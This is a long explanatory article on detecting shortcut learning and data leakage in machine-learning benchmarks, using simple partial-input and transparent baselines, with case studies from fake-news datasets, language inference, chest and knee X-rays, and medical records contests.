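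A partial-input test can withhold almost all of the input. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines ISOT, a popular collection of real and fake news. It has 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 articles from websites that fact-checkers had flagged as unreliable. Researchers often report scores above 0.98 on ISOT, which is surprising because checking whether a story is true usually takes evidence from outside the story.

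Verma trained a logistic regression on the subject label alone, and it reached an F1 of 1.000. Real articles carry one of two subject labels and fake ones carry one of six others, so the label is enough to identify the class. *FakeSwarm* (2023), a paper on a fake-news detector, had examined the same column and judged it useless for telling the two classes apart, though it did note that articles beginning with "Reuters" were always real and removed the tag. People can easily miss a leak that a one-column baseline would find in seconds. The corpus is still in use, for example in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026).

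The articles themselves contain two further leaks. The Reuters tag appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. With an ordinary random split, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also appear word for word in the training set. A logistic regression on titles and texts scored 0.9935 with both leaks in place and 0.9814 after Verma removed them, a drop of only 1.2 points. Verma presents this as the effect of removing all three leaks, but the model that scored 0.9935 did not use the subject label, so the drop reflects the removal of only the other two.

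The score stayed high because the two classes differ in house style throughout. Reuters reporters use "said" and name the day of the week, while articles from the other sites contain "featured image" and "video". Training on just 543 articles gave an F1 of 0.933. When Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, the score was still 0.926. Removing individual words therefore can't turn this collection into a test of truthfulness.

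### What a larger model did with the same data

Verma then compared the best linear model, a weighted sum of word and word-pair frequencies, with DistilBERT, a neural network with about 66 million parameters. Both were trained on the cleaned articles and compared on three tests. The first used a random split. The second used new topics, with the models trained mainly on political news and tested on world news and other subjects. The third used the 1,267 test statements from LIAR, an independent collection of short political claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

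| Test | Measure | Linear model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | F1 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Random split | Average precision | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New topics | Average precision | 0.948 | 0.871 |
| New topics | AUC | 0.987 | 0.965 |
| LIAR | AUC | 0.562 | 0.569 |

Average precision is the mean of the precision values measured at each fake article as one goes down a model's ranking from most to least suspicious. On new topics, the linear model lost 5.2 points and DistilBERT lost 12.9. Verma concludes that DistilBERT, the larger model, exploited the shortcut more efficiently.

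Some of that loss came from a drop in the share of fake articles, from 46% in the random test to 12% in the new one. Average precision depends on that share, though Verma treats the measure as unaffected by it. Measured by AUC, which is unaffected, DistilBERT still lost more than the other model (3.5 points versus 1.2), but both kept most of their ability to rank the articles.

The comparison also depends on the choice of linear model. Logistic regression's average precision fell 9.7 points to 0.902. DistilBERT averaged 0.861 over five training runs and reached 0.923 in its best run, so logistic regression's score falls within DistilBERT's range. These results are decent evidence that a larger model didn't avoid the shortcut, but weaker evidence that larger models in general rely on it more.

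DistilBERT did much worse in practice than the ranking suggests. At its normal cut-off, it labelled nearly every article on the new topics fake, and its F1 fell to 0.26. It had scored 0.9995 on validation articles, which Verma had set aside from the training topics to choose the best version of the model. Splitting the articles by date did not reveal the problem either, since both models did almost as well on later articles as on random ones. The publishers' styles had hardly changed over the period.

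On LIAR, both models ranked statements only slightly better than chance, and both were less accurate than a rule that calls every statement real (56%). LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles about 415, so the difference in length probably explains some of the failure. *Transforming Fake News* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which a neural network trained on ISOT also did poorly on another fake-news dataset.

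### When equal scores are a warning

On the random split, the linear model and DistilBERT differed by less than 0.01 in F1, and even naive Bayes scored 0.956. A weighted sum of word frequencies can't check a claim against the facts, so if it scores 0.99, the test must be measuring something easier than truthfulness. A neural network that scores the same has probably learned the same shortcut. A researcher who looked only at the performance gap would have missed this problem, because equal scores normally suggest that the black box isn't exploiting anything the simple model lacks.

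This reasoning only works for tasks that should be beyond the simple model. On tables with meaningful columns, Rudin expects simple and complex models to perform about equally well, so similar scores there are not suspicious. Similar scores are also stronger evidence of a shortcut when they are near-perfect than when they are middling, which may only mean that neither model has learned the task well.

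### What a failed baseline leaves open

Feng and colleagues showed that a dataset can contain a shortcut even when a partial-input baseline does no better than chance, because the shortcut may depend on both parts of the input.

Suppose a team builds a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with sentences from a British newspaper and an American one. The team takes both sentences from the same paper if the second follows from the first, and one from each paper if it doesn't. Every sentence happens to contain a word that the two countries spell differently, such as "colour" or "color".

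| First sentence | Second sentence | Does it follow? | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling | British spelling | Yes | 25% |
| American spelling | American spelling | Yes | 25% |
| British spelling | American spelling | No | 25% |
| American spelling | British spelling | No | 25% |

A model that sees only the second sentence can't use spelling to predict the answer, because half of the British-spelled sentences follow from the first sentence and half don't. The same is true of a model that sees only the first sentence, so both partial-input baselines score 50%. A model that sees both can answer "yes" whenever the spellings match and get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

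A logistic regression with one column for each sentence's spelling would miss this too. If we write British as +1 and American as −1, the answer is the product of the two values, and no weighted sum of them can reproduce it. A decision tree that splits on one spelling and then the other can reproduce it, as can any model with a column recording whether the spellings match. It therefore makes sense to add a simple model that is given crude comparisons between the parts to the partial-input baselines.

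Feng and colleagues built a similar trap by inserting code words into SNLI, then looked for natural cases. They gave BERT the hypothesis plus a single word of the premise, its last noun. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so the extra word let BERT solve about 15% of the items that it could not solve from the hypothesis alone. In one, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". In the training data, captions that end in "camera" often describe somebody smiling. Feng and colleagues regard this as a pure artifact because the noun looks useless to a person. That may be a little strict, since people do tend to smile for cameras, but relying on that association is not the reasoning that the test was meant to measure.

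Word overlap is a more common shortcut of this kind, and a hypothesis-only model can't detect it because it isn't given the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the SNLI hypotheses that follow from their premise use only words from it, compared with 0.2% of the others. Because the three labels are about equally common, a rule that predicts "follows" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis would be right about 96% of the time it applied (8.8 out of 9.2). To catch models that depend on word overlap, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced test pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise.

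Questions about photographs have many such shortcuts. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched a large dataset for simple rules that predict the answer from words in the question and objects in the picture. About 90% of the 1.12 million rules they found needed both. For example, if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket, the answer is "tennis" 98% of the time. They then collected the test items on which every applicable rule gives a wrong answer. A widely used model scored 63.5% on the whole test and 33.9% on these items. Part of that drop is expected, because items that break every common pattern are probably hard in other ways.

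Designing a dataset to defeat partial-input models doesn't guarantee that it is free of shortcuts either. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a test whose makers chose the wrong answers to fool such models, but which BERT solved easily with the full input. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) is a sentence-pair test that people wrote to be difficult for existing models. On its second and third rounds, a hypothesis-only model scored 42.6% and 41.5%, close to the full-input model's 43.3% and 43.0%. The full model may have got nearly all of its small advantage over guessing from the hypotheses.

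A baseline can also fail because it is too weak. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) tested a language model on questions about videos and images without showing it the videos or images. On the multiple-choice questions of one benchmark, VSI-Bench, the model scored 25.5%, about what guessing would give. After training on the text of the benchmark's questions, it scored 13.6 points higher. Testing an existing model without this training would have missed most of the shortcut.

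*SEA-NLI* (2026) tested two language models on only the hypotheses from its new dataset on Southeast Asian culture. Their F1 scores were between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% that the paper expected from guessing, and it concluded that answering requires both the premise and the hypothesis. Scores this low are weak evidence about the dataset. If F1 is an average over three equally common labels, a model that always gives the same label scores only 17%, so these models may have given mostly one label because the premise was missing.

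*PetriBench* (2026) tests reasoning about Petri nets, diagrams that describe how a process can move from one state to another. Its developers fitted linear models to simple counts, such as the size of each net. For all six types of question, the models' accuracy stayed within about five points of a trivial guess. The developers concluded only that these counts do not give the answers away.

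## What can serve as the simple baseline when the input is an image?

The obvious transparent baseline for an image is a logistic regression with one weight per pixel, but it does badly on most tasks, whether or not the neural network it is compared with has learned a shortcut. Unlike the age column in a table, a pixel position has no fixed meaning. It may show a rib in one X-ray and lung in the next, because patients differ in size and in how they stand.

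Suppose each image is a ring of 100 pixels, two of them bright. The bright pixels touch if the patient is ill and lie apart if the patient is healthy. If the pair can fall anywhere on the ring, every pixel is bright in 2% of the images in both groups. No individual pixel then helps logistic regression tell the groups apart, so its AUC is 0.5. A network that detects touching bright pixels classifies every image correctly. The gap between the two models is as large as it could be, although the data contain no leak.

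A raw-pixel model's result is more informative when the model succeeds than when it fails. The model can use a cue that always appears in the same place, such as the corners in the pictures of stars and moons, or a label at the edge of an X-ray. If it does well at a diagnosis that should need more than that, something at a fixed position probably reveals the answer.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, strengthened the linear model by feeding it 1,024 features from a network trained on everyday photographs. Its score dropped at least as much at new hospitals as their full network's did, so the simple final step gave no protection against shortcuts. The model also isn't transparent, because nobody can interpret the 1,024 features. A better option is to follow partial-input baselines and give a model only information that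 should not be enough for the task.

### Hospital and patient records alone

The simplest baseline leaves out the image altogether. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The network learned to recognise hospitals. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

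Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. After outside reviewers had seen the analysis, the team added a baseline that ignores the X-ray and ranks patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate. It scored 0.861. A short calculation shows why. For a yes-or-no column, the AUC is the average of two shares: the positives that it flags and the negatives that it doesn't. About 92% of the test X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from NIH, so

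(0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86

Recognising the hospital doesn't help when all the X-rays come from the same one, and there the network's AUC was only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). Its combined AUC was 0.931. About three quarters of the patient pairs behind that figure come from different hospitals, and the network must have ranked about 98% of them correctly. It could have done so largely by recognising the hospital, which a second network correctly identified for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two places.

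Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in rates caused the inflated score. They drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every sample had the same overall pneumonia rate, but the cases were split differently between the hospitals. The scores in the second column below are calculated from those rates, and the other scores are theirs.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
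|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but it scored worse on X-rays from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so each score there could be off by about 0.09 either way. Even so, the network did reliably better at its training hospitals than in Indiana in all four unequal samples, though not in the balanced one.

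Using images from only one hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell whether a portable X-ray was taken on a ward or in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the archive stored one maker's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

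A model trained only on records can even outperform the image network. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture.

| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.78 |
| Patient: age, sex, body mass index, pain, recent fall | 0.79 |
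| Hospital process: scanner, department, urgency of the order and similar | 0.89 |
| All three | 0.91 |

The performance gap between the X-ray model and the process model is −0.11, so only the baseline alarm goes off. To test whether the X-ray model relied on the same information, Badgeley and colleagues paired each fracture in the test set with a fracture-free X-ray that had similar records, so that the records no longer predicted which X-ray showed a fracture. The X-ray model scored 0.77 with random pairing, 0.76 after matching on age and sex, 0.67 after matching on all the patient variables, and 0.52, which is no better than chance, after matching on the process variables as well.

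This X-ray model was weak. The team shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels, ran it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and reduced the output to ten numbers before fitting a logistic regression. These steps could easily lose a thin fracture line. The team also applied the matching test to a stronger model by Gale and colleagues from Adelaide, which zoomed in on the hip joint at higher resolution. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, but the result suggests that this model really detected fractures.

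When a model infers information from the image that is also in the patient's records, the effect depends on how the model is used. The extra information may help a program that works alone, but a radiologist who already knows about the patient's fall may count it twice, once from the notes and once from the model's score. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this double counting by combining the X-ray model's output with the patient variables as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together.

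### The background or the border alone

Some shortcuts don't appear in the records, such as differences in how two collections cropped their images. To look for these, researchers can black out the part of the image that shows the disease and run a partial-input baseline on the rest. This baseline is usually a network itself, so it isn't transparent, but if only the lungs show the disease, a model given the image without them should do no better than chance. A better score doesn't always mean there is a shortcut, because the outline of the blacked-out area may carry information (an enlarged heart changes the visible shape of the lungs) and some diseases leave real signs elsewhere in the image.

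The COVID-19 detectors of 2020 show how well information outside the lungs can predict the label. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a typical training set from that year, with 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. A one-column model given only the source of each image would therefore score a perfect 1. The network trained on this set did very well on held-out images from it but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, likewise found high accuracy on sources in the training data and poor accuracy on new ones.

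DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to see what changed the network's predictions. Radiographers place a small marker in the image to show left and right, and its style differed between the two sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 far more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones up to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds. Unlike a background-only score, edits like these test the trained network itself.

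Shortcut learning in these models seems to have done little harm. *Allen School researchers discover medical AI models rely on shortcuts* (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021) reports that DeGrave thought such models were rarely or never used clinically, although one of them, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals for unclear purposes.

A background-only model can also miss a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* (2025) used masking and found strong evidence of shortcut learning in chest X-rays, but no sign of it in retinal photographs used to detect glaucoma, an eye disease. The glaucoma models may still rely on a shortcut, because it could lie in the same place as the disease, where no mask can separate the two.

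Some shortcuts are properties of the whole image rather than of one region. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used models that each detect one such property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these models can separate the COVID-19 cases from the rest, that property is available as a shortcut. The paper found both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

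### Adding up small patches

Ordinary photographs rarely come with hospital records, and the background is often a fair clue to what they show. Here a different kind of restriction is useful. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets that never see more than a small square of the photograph at a time. If *f* turns a patch into a list of features, and *w*_c holds the weights for class *c*, the score for that class is the average over all *n* patches:

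score(*c*) = (1/*n*) × [*w*_c · *f*(patch 1) + … + *w*_c · *f*(patch *n*)]

This is the image version of a word count. The model ignores where the patches are, so it would treat five loose wheels as stronger evidence for a bicycle than the two wheels of an actual bicycle. Anyone can see how much each patch contributed to the answer, but *f* is still a deep network, so the model is only partly transparent.

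The photographs measured 224 by 224 pixels. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the model's top five guesses, out of 1,000 possible labels, included the right one in 87.6% of cases. With patches of 17 by 17, they did so in 80.5%. VGG-16, a standard network that sees the whole photograph, reached 90.1%, and its score fell only to 79.4% when Brendel and Bethge scrambled the photographs so that textures survived but overall shapes did not. As with the fake-news articles, the small gap (2.5 points between VGG-16 and the model with the larger patches) is a warning if the benchmark is meant to measure whether a network recognises objects by their shape. Networks deeper than VGG-16 responded more to relations between distant parts of the image, so patches don't explain everything that the best networks do.

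Because the model adds up the patch scores, it also shows which patches matter. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers tend to pose for photos holding their catch.

### Knee X-rays and beer

A team at Dartmouth Health, including Brandon Hill and Peter Schilling, trained networks on a task with no plausible medical basis: predicting from knee X-rays whether a patient avoids beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. In related work, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, identified the clinical centre from knee X-rays with over 95% accuracy. If eating and drinking habits differ between regions or between the sexes, a network can partly predict them by recognising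 the centre or the patient's sex.

According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the cues included differences in equipment and site markers, and a network could even learn the year of the X-ray. Removing such cues helped only a little, because the networks then found others. That is a good reason to prefer a records-only baseline over cleaning the images. A model given only the centre, scanner, year, age and sex would show how much of the 0.73 can be achieved without the X-ray itself, without the need to find every trace of those facts in the pixels.

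### Signals that experts cannot see

A prediction can be correct even if a doctor can't explain it. Networks can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, an association that *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* lists among those discovered through deep learning. Networks can also predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally thought was impossible.

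*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) used simple baselines to test whether characteristics such as build and disease could explain how well networks predict race from images. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the recorded diseases at most 0.61, and breast density with age 0.61. With age, sex, disease and build combined, logistic regression scored 0.65, and a random forest and XGBoost scored 0.64 each, while the networks that saw the chest X-rays scored above 0.95. The more flexible models did no better than logistic regression on the records, so a weak choice of model does not explain the gap of at least 0.30.

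A gap that large should prompt a test on new data. In their preprint *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks on each of three large chest X-ray collections and tested them on the other two. The AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.96 and 0.98 every time. On chest CT scans, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.87 and 0.90 at other hospitals, still far above chance.

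They also tried to locate the signal and couldn't. They cut each X-ray into a grid of nine squares and trained on a single square, which gave scores between 0.81 and 0.88 for the six upper squares and between 0.60 and 0.75 for the bottom three. Blacking out any one square left the score at 0.90 or 0.91. A text label in one corner could not produce this pattern. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, kept only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey, and race was still detectable.

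Part of the signal may come from how staff take the X-rays rather than from the body. The networks still worked when Gichoya and colleagues restricted the data to one hospital or one type of equipment, but according to the title of a later paper, *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), technical settings do play a role. One study found a weaker effect, with its network reaching only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues think this may be due to how that team pre-trained the network.

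### A real signal can be a shortcut for another task

If the task is to predict a patient's recorded race or sex, these signals are exactly what the network should find. They become shortcuts when the task is to detect a disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that men make up 60% of the COVID-19 patients and 45% of everyone else. Sex alone then gives an AUC of

(0.60 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.575

A network that recognises sex from the X-ray can score 0.575 without detecting disease. It will keep that advantage at every hospital with the same sex imbalance, so external validation there can't expose the shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks recognised sex about as well in external data as in internal data, and concluded that some of their COVID-19 model's remaining performance in Spain could be spurious too. A records-only baseline that includes sex would expose this shortcut, since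 it also scores 0.575 without an image.

Networks learn such information even when they aren't trained to predict it. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to find diseases in chest X-rays, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal features. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. The network therefore encodes race, but it may not use race in its diagnoses. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (2024) gives some evidence that encoding demographics affects diagnoses. It reports that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest differences in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This is a correlation across models, and something else about them could explain it.

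In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish a network that uses sex to make a diagnosis from one that only encodes it. They compare three networks: the one under audit, one trained to make the same diagnosis on data in which the disease is equally common in both sexes, and one trained to predict sex. For each network, they rank the regions of the image by their influence on the output. If the audited network's ranking shifts away from the balanced network's and towards the sex predictor's, the audited network is probably relying on sex. The balanced network serves as the baseline. It is useful because its training data gave it no reason to rely on sex, and it does not need to be interpretable.

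### Shortcut checks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now have ready-made tools for these checks. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) introduces free software that looks for problems in a collection of X-rays before anyone trains a model on it. *RoentMod* (2026) tests trained models by adding synthetic signs of one disease to a normal X-ray and checking whether the model also raises its estimates for other diseases, as several existing models did. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) searches for shortcuts in the internal features of large pre-trained models. A flaw in one of these models can spread to every application that a hospital builds on it.

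Everyday practice has changed less. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, checked systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tumours. Nearly all the public training sets and tests draw on the same archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas. Every patient in one popular test also appeared in a widely used training set. In another benchmark, 83% of the test patients were also in its training data, the same error as splitting brain scans by slice. A third benchmark kept training and test patients separate, but every test patient came from a hospital that was also in the training data.

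Laboratories stain and scan their slides differently. The audit measured the similarity between pairs of slides using TITAN, a pre-trained model for slide images, on a scale where 1 means identical. Pairs from different hospitals averaged 0.23, pairs from different patients at the same hospital 0.74, and pairs from the same patient 0.90. Most of the similarity between two slides from one patient is therefore also found between slides from different patients at the same hospital.

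Knee research has similar weaknesses. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (2026) reviewed 33 studies that use scans to predict how the disease will develop. Of these, 97% trained their models on the same dataset, and only 27% tested them on outside data. The median AUC was 0.87 for predicting surgery and 0.78 for predicting physical damage to the joint. The review notes that surgery also depends on things other than disease, such as access to care, so part of the higher score may reflect those factors rather than the condition of the knee.

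## How does reading a transparent model reveal the leaking feature?

Someone who reads a simple model fitted to columns in a table or words in a document can often find the feature behind a suspicious score, because those inputs have meanings. Four techniques are common: scoring each feature alone, reading the weights of a linear model, plotting an additive model's curves, and deleting the suspected features and refitting.

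Software can find some leaks without anyone reading a model. Alturayeif and Hassine (2025), in *Data leakage detection in machine learning code*, prefer automated code checks to manual inspection, which they consider slow and prone to error. But their checks only cover test data used in training, repeated use of the test set, and preparing the training and test sets together. A drug column that reveals a diagnosis involves none of these faults, so someone has to notice it.

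### Scoring each feature alone

The quickest check is to measure how well each feature predicts the outcome by itself and flag any that nearly determines it. In the 2008 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest, teams had to detect breast cancer from 117 unexplained measurements of suspicious spots on X-rays. The training data covered 1,712 patients, 118 of them with cancer. *Breast Cancer Identification* (Perlich, Melville and colleagues, 2008), the winning team's paper, reports that the patient number predicted cancer, though it should have been meaningless.

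| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The organisers later explained that they had combined records from different periods to get more cancer cases. Ranking patients by these four ranges alone gives an AUC of about 0.95, calculated from the table. This figure is slightly optimistic because the team set the boundary at 4,870,000 after seeing the labels, but the pattern also held in the contest's test data.

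The leak mattered much more for the contest's task of identifying healthy patients than for its task of finding cancers. In the cancer task, where the aim was to have few false alarms, adding the ranges raised the detection rate of the team's linear model from 83% to 88%. The other task was to list as many healthy patients as possible without including anyone with cancer. Models without the patient number made their first mistake within about 200 patients, while models with it made theirs at around 1,100. The gap alarm would not have gone off, since linear models did better than the more flexible ones the team tried.

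An automatic scan needs a threshold. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, presents a package for the statistical language R that rescales each feature's AUC so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

score = 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

The scan flags a feature when its score reaches 0.9, which means an AUC of at least 0.95 or at most 0.05. If it treated the KDD patient number as an ordinary quantity, the AUC would be about 0.89, assuming that sick and healthy patients are evenly mixed within each range. That gives a score of 0.79, so the scan would miss the leak. A lower threshold would catch it but would also flag more legitimate predictors.

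Korkmaz tested the scan by planting four kinds of leak in simulated data with random outcomes. The scan flagged a noisy copy of the outcome in all 50 runs, but never flagged the average outcome of a patient's repeated visits, the average outcome of a laboratory batch, or a measurement from the future. The future measurement carried no information about the random outcome, so missing it was not a failure.

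The package also has a multivariate scan, which condenses all the features into a few combinations and tests whether a model built on those predicts the outcome. This scan flagged 74% of the leaky runs and 6% of the clean ones. But when Korkmaz added real signal to the data, it flagged every run, including the clean ones. The scan can detect leaks spread over several features, but it can't distinguish them from legitimate predictors.

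### Reading the coefficients

A linear model's coefficients show what each feature adds to the prediction with the others held fixed. They are especially useful for text, because sorting thousands of phrases by weight brings the phrases that give away the label to the top.

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the outcome of claims in UK employment tribunals from short summaries of the facts. A claimant would want such a forecast before the hearing, but the summaries came from judgments, which judges write after deciding the case. A linear model using 5,000 three-word phrases reached a macro F1 of 0.623, compared with about 0.51 for employment-law specialists who saw the same summaries. One of its heavily weighted phrases was "claimant failed to", which predicted a loss and reads like a judge's finding.

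To find phrases that disclose the outcome, the team had a language model classify all 5,000 without seeing their weights. The 200 it marked were more likely than the rest to have very large weights. But the list is unreliable. Two legal reviewers agreed with each other on 73% of a sample of 30 phrases, and the language model agreed with one of them on 67% and with the other on 53%. The list includes "unauthorised deduction from", which predicted a win. This phrase comes from the usual name for a claim about unpaid wages, which the claimant would know before the hearing, and it may predict a win because such claims succeed more often.

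Whether the leak shows up also depends on how researchers divide the text into features. Most of the models did better on claims where reviewers had spotted a giveaway, but a linear model using single words did not. The words "claimant" and "failed" reveal much less separately than together.

A coefficient's size can also mislead because it depends on the feature's unit. The KDD patient numbers run into the millions, so the weight for a difference of one would be tiny and could look negligible. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation puts the weights on a common scale.

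Correlated features make a leak harder to spot. Suppose a leaking column would get a weight of 4 by itself, but the table contains five nearly identical versions of it. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 16 for a single weight of 4 but only 3.2 for five weights of 0.8 (5 × 0.8²). It therefore spreads the weight across all five columns, and none of them stands out. Grouping correlated columns before reading the weights makes such a leak easier to see.

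### Plotting the curves

A single coefficient can only show risk rising or falling steadily with a feature, and some leaks don't follow that pattern. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) describes another contest from 2008, in which teams had to identify hospital patients with pneumonia. The organisers deleted the pneumonia codes from the records, which left some pneumonia patients with no diagnosis codes at all.

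A logistic regression that treated the number of codes as a numeric variable had an AUC of 0.80. With a separate weight for each possible number of codes, it reached 0.88, because it could assign a high risk to records with no codes. Rosset and colleagues argue that such a large improvement from a small change should have raised concerns. The shape of the relationship should also have raised concerns, since there is no obvious medical reason for an empty record to indicate pneumonia.

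An additive model would show that shape in a plot, because it has a curve for each feature instead of a single weight.

*InterpretML* (2019) introduced the explainable boosting machine, which builds these curves from decision trees. It works on one feature at a time and takes very small steps, so the order of features doesn't matter. It can also add terms for pairs of features, which people can read as heat maps.

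*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known example of reading such a model. In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that learned readable rules found that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die.

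Asthma patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. The project rejected the neural networks because nobody could tell what similar patterns they had learned. Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model with ten pairwise interaction terms to 14,199 patients and found the same effect. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so nobody could have detected the problem from these scores.

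The lower predicted risk for asthma patients is a treatment effect, not leakage. Doctors know about a patient's asthma before admission, and the prediction is correct for patients who receive the usual care. External validation would confirm it at any hospital that treats asthma just as aggressively. The prediction becomes dangerous if a hospital uses it to send asthma patients home, because they then lose the care that lowered their risk. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the same kind of model suitable for health insurers but in need of repair before it guides treatment.

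An expert can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it. Dropping the asthma column and refitting is riskier, because a related feature such as wheezing could pick up part of the same effect.

Other curves in the model reflected the habits of doctors and record keepers. Most patients had a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, because nobody had measured it or staff had assumed it was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk, which suggests doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy. If so, whether the test was ordered is a proxy for the doctor's opinion. That is a fair input for a model used after the tests, but it is leakage if someone claims the model can assess patients before a doctor sees them.

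The same problem can affect models meant to give early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the inputs include orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, the model can score well by raising the alarm after a doctor already suspects an infection. Curves or coefficients for the orders would show this reliance, and using only data recorded before the first order would test how much warning the model gives.

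The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. When Caruana and colleagues checked, they found no recorded values in that range, apparently because staff had entered every normal heart rate as 0. Caruana also warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human decisions or policies. Filling in missing values can also distort the curves, as in intensive-care data, where a method based on random forests produced spikes. A similar plot might have exposed the filled-in values in the civil war data.

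A feature's curve also depends on the algorithm used to fit the model. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) found that different ways of fitting additive models to the same data can give contradictory explanations. Models that used only a few features could miss patterns altogether, so a model with very few features may leave out the column that a black box is exploiting. Adding columns is also risky, because redundant features can make explainable boosting machines show spurious interactions (Charran and Das Mahapatra, 2023, *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*).

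### Deleting the suspects and refitting

After finding a suspect feature, researchers can delete it and measure how far the model's score falls. Watson and colleagues ran three versions of this test on the tribunal data.

| Phrases the linear model could use | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 0.623 |
| Only the 200 marked as disclosing the outcome | 0.561 |
| All 5,000 in training, but the 200 hidden in testing | 0.609 |
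| All except the 200, in both training and testing | 0.616 |

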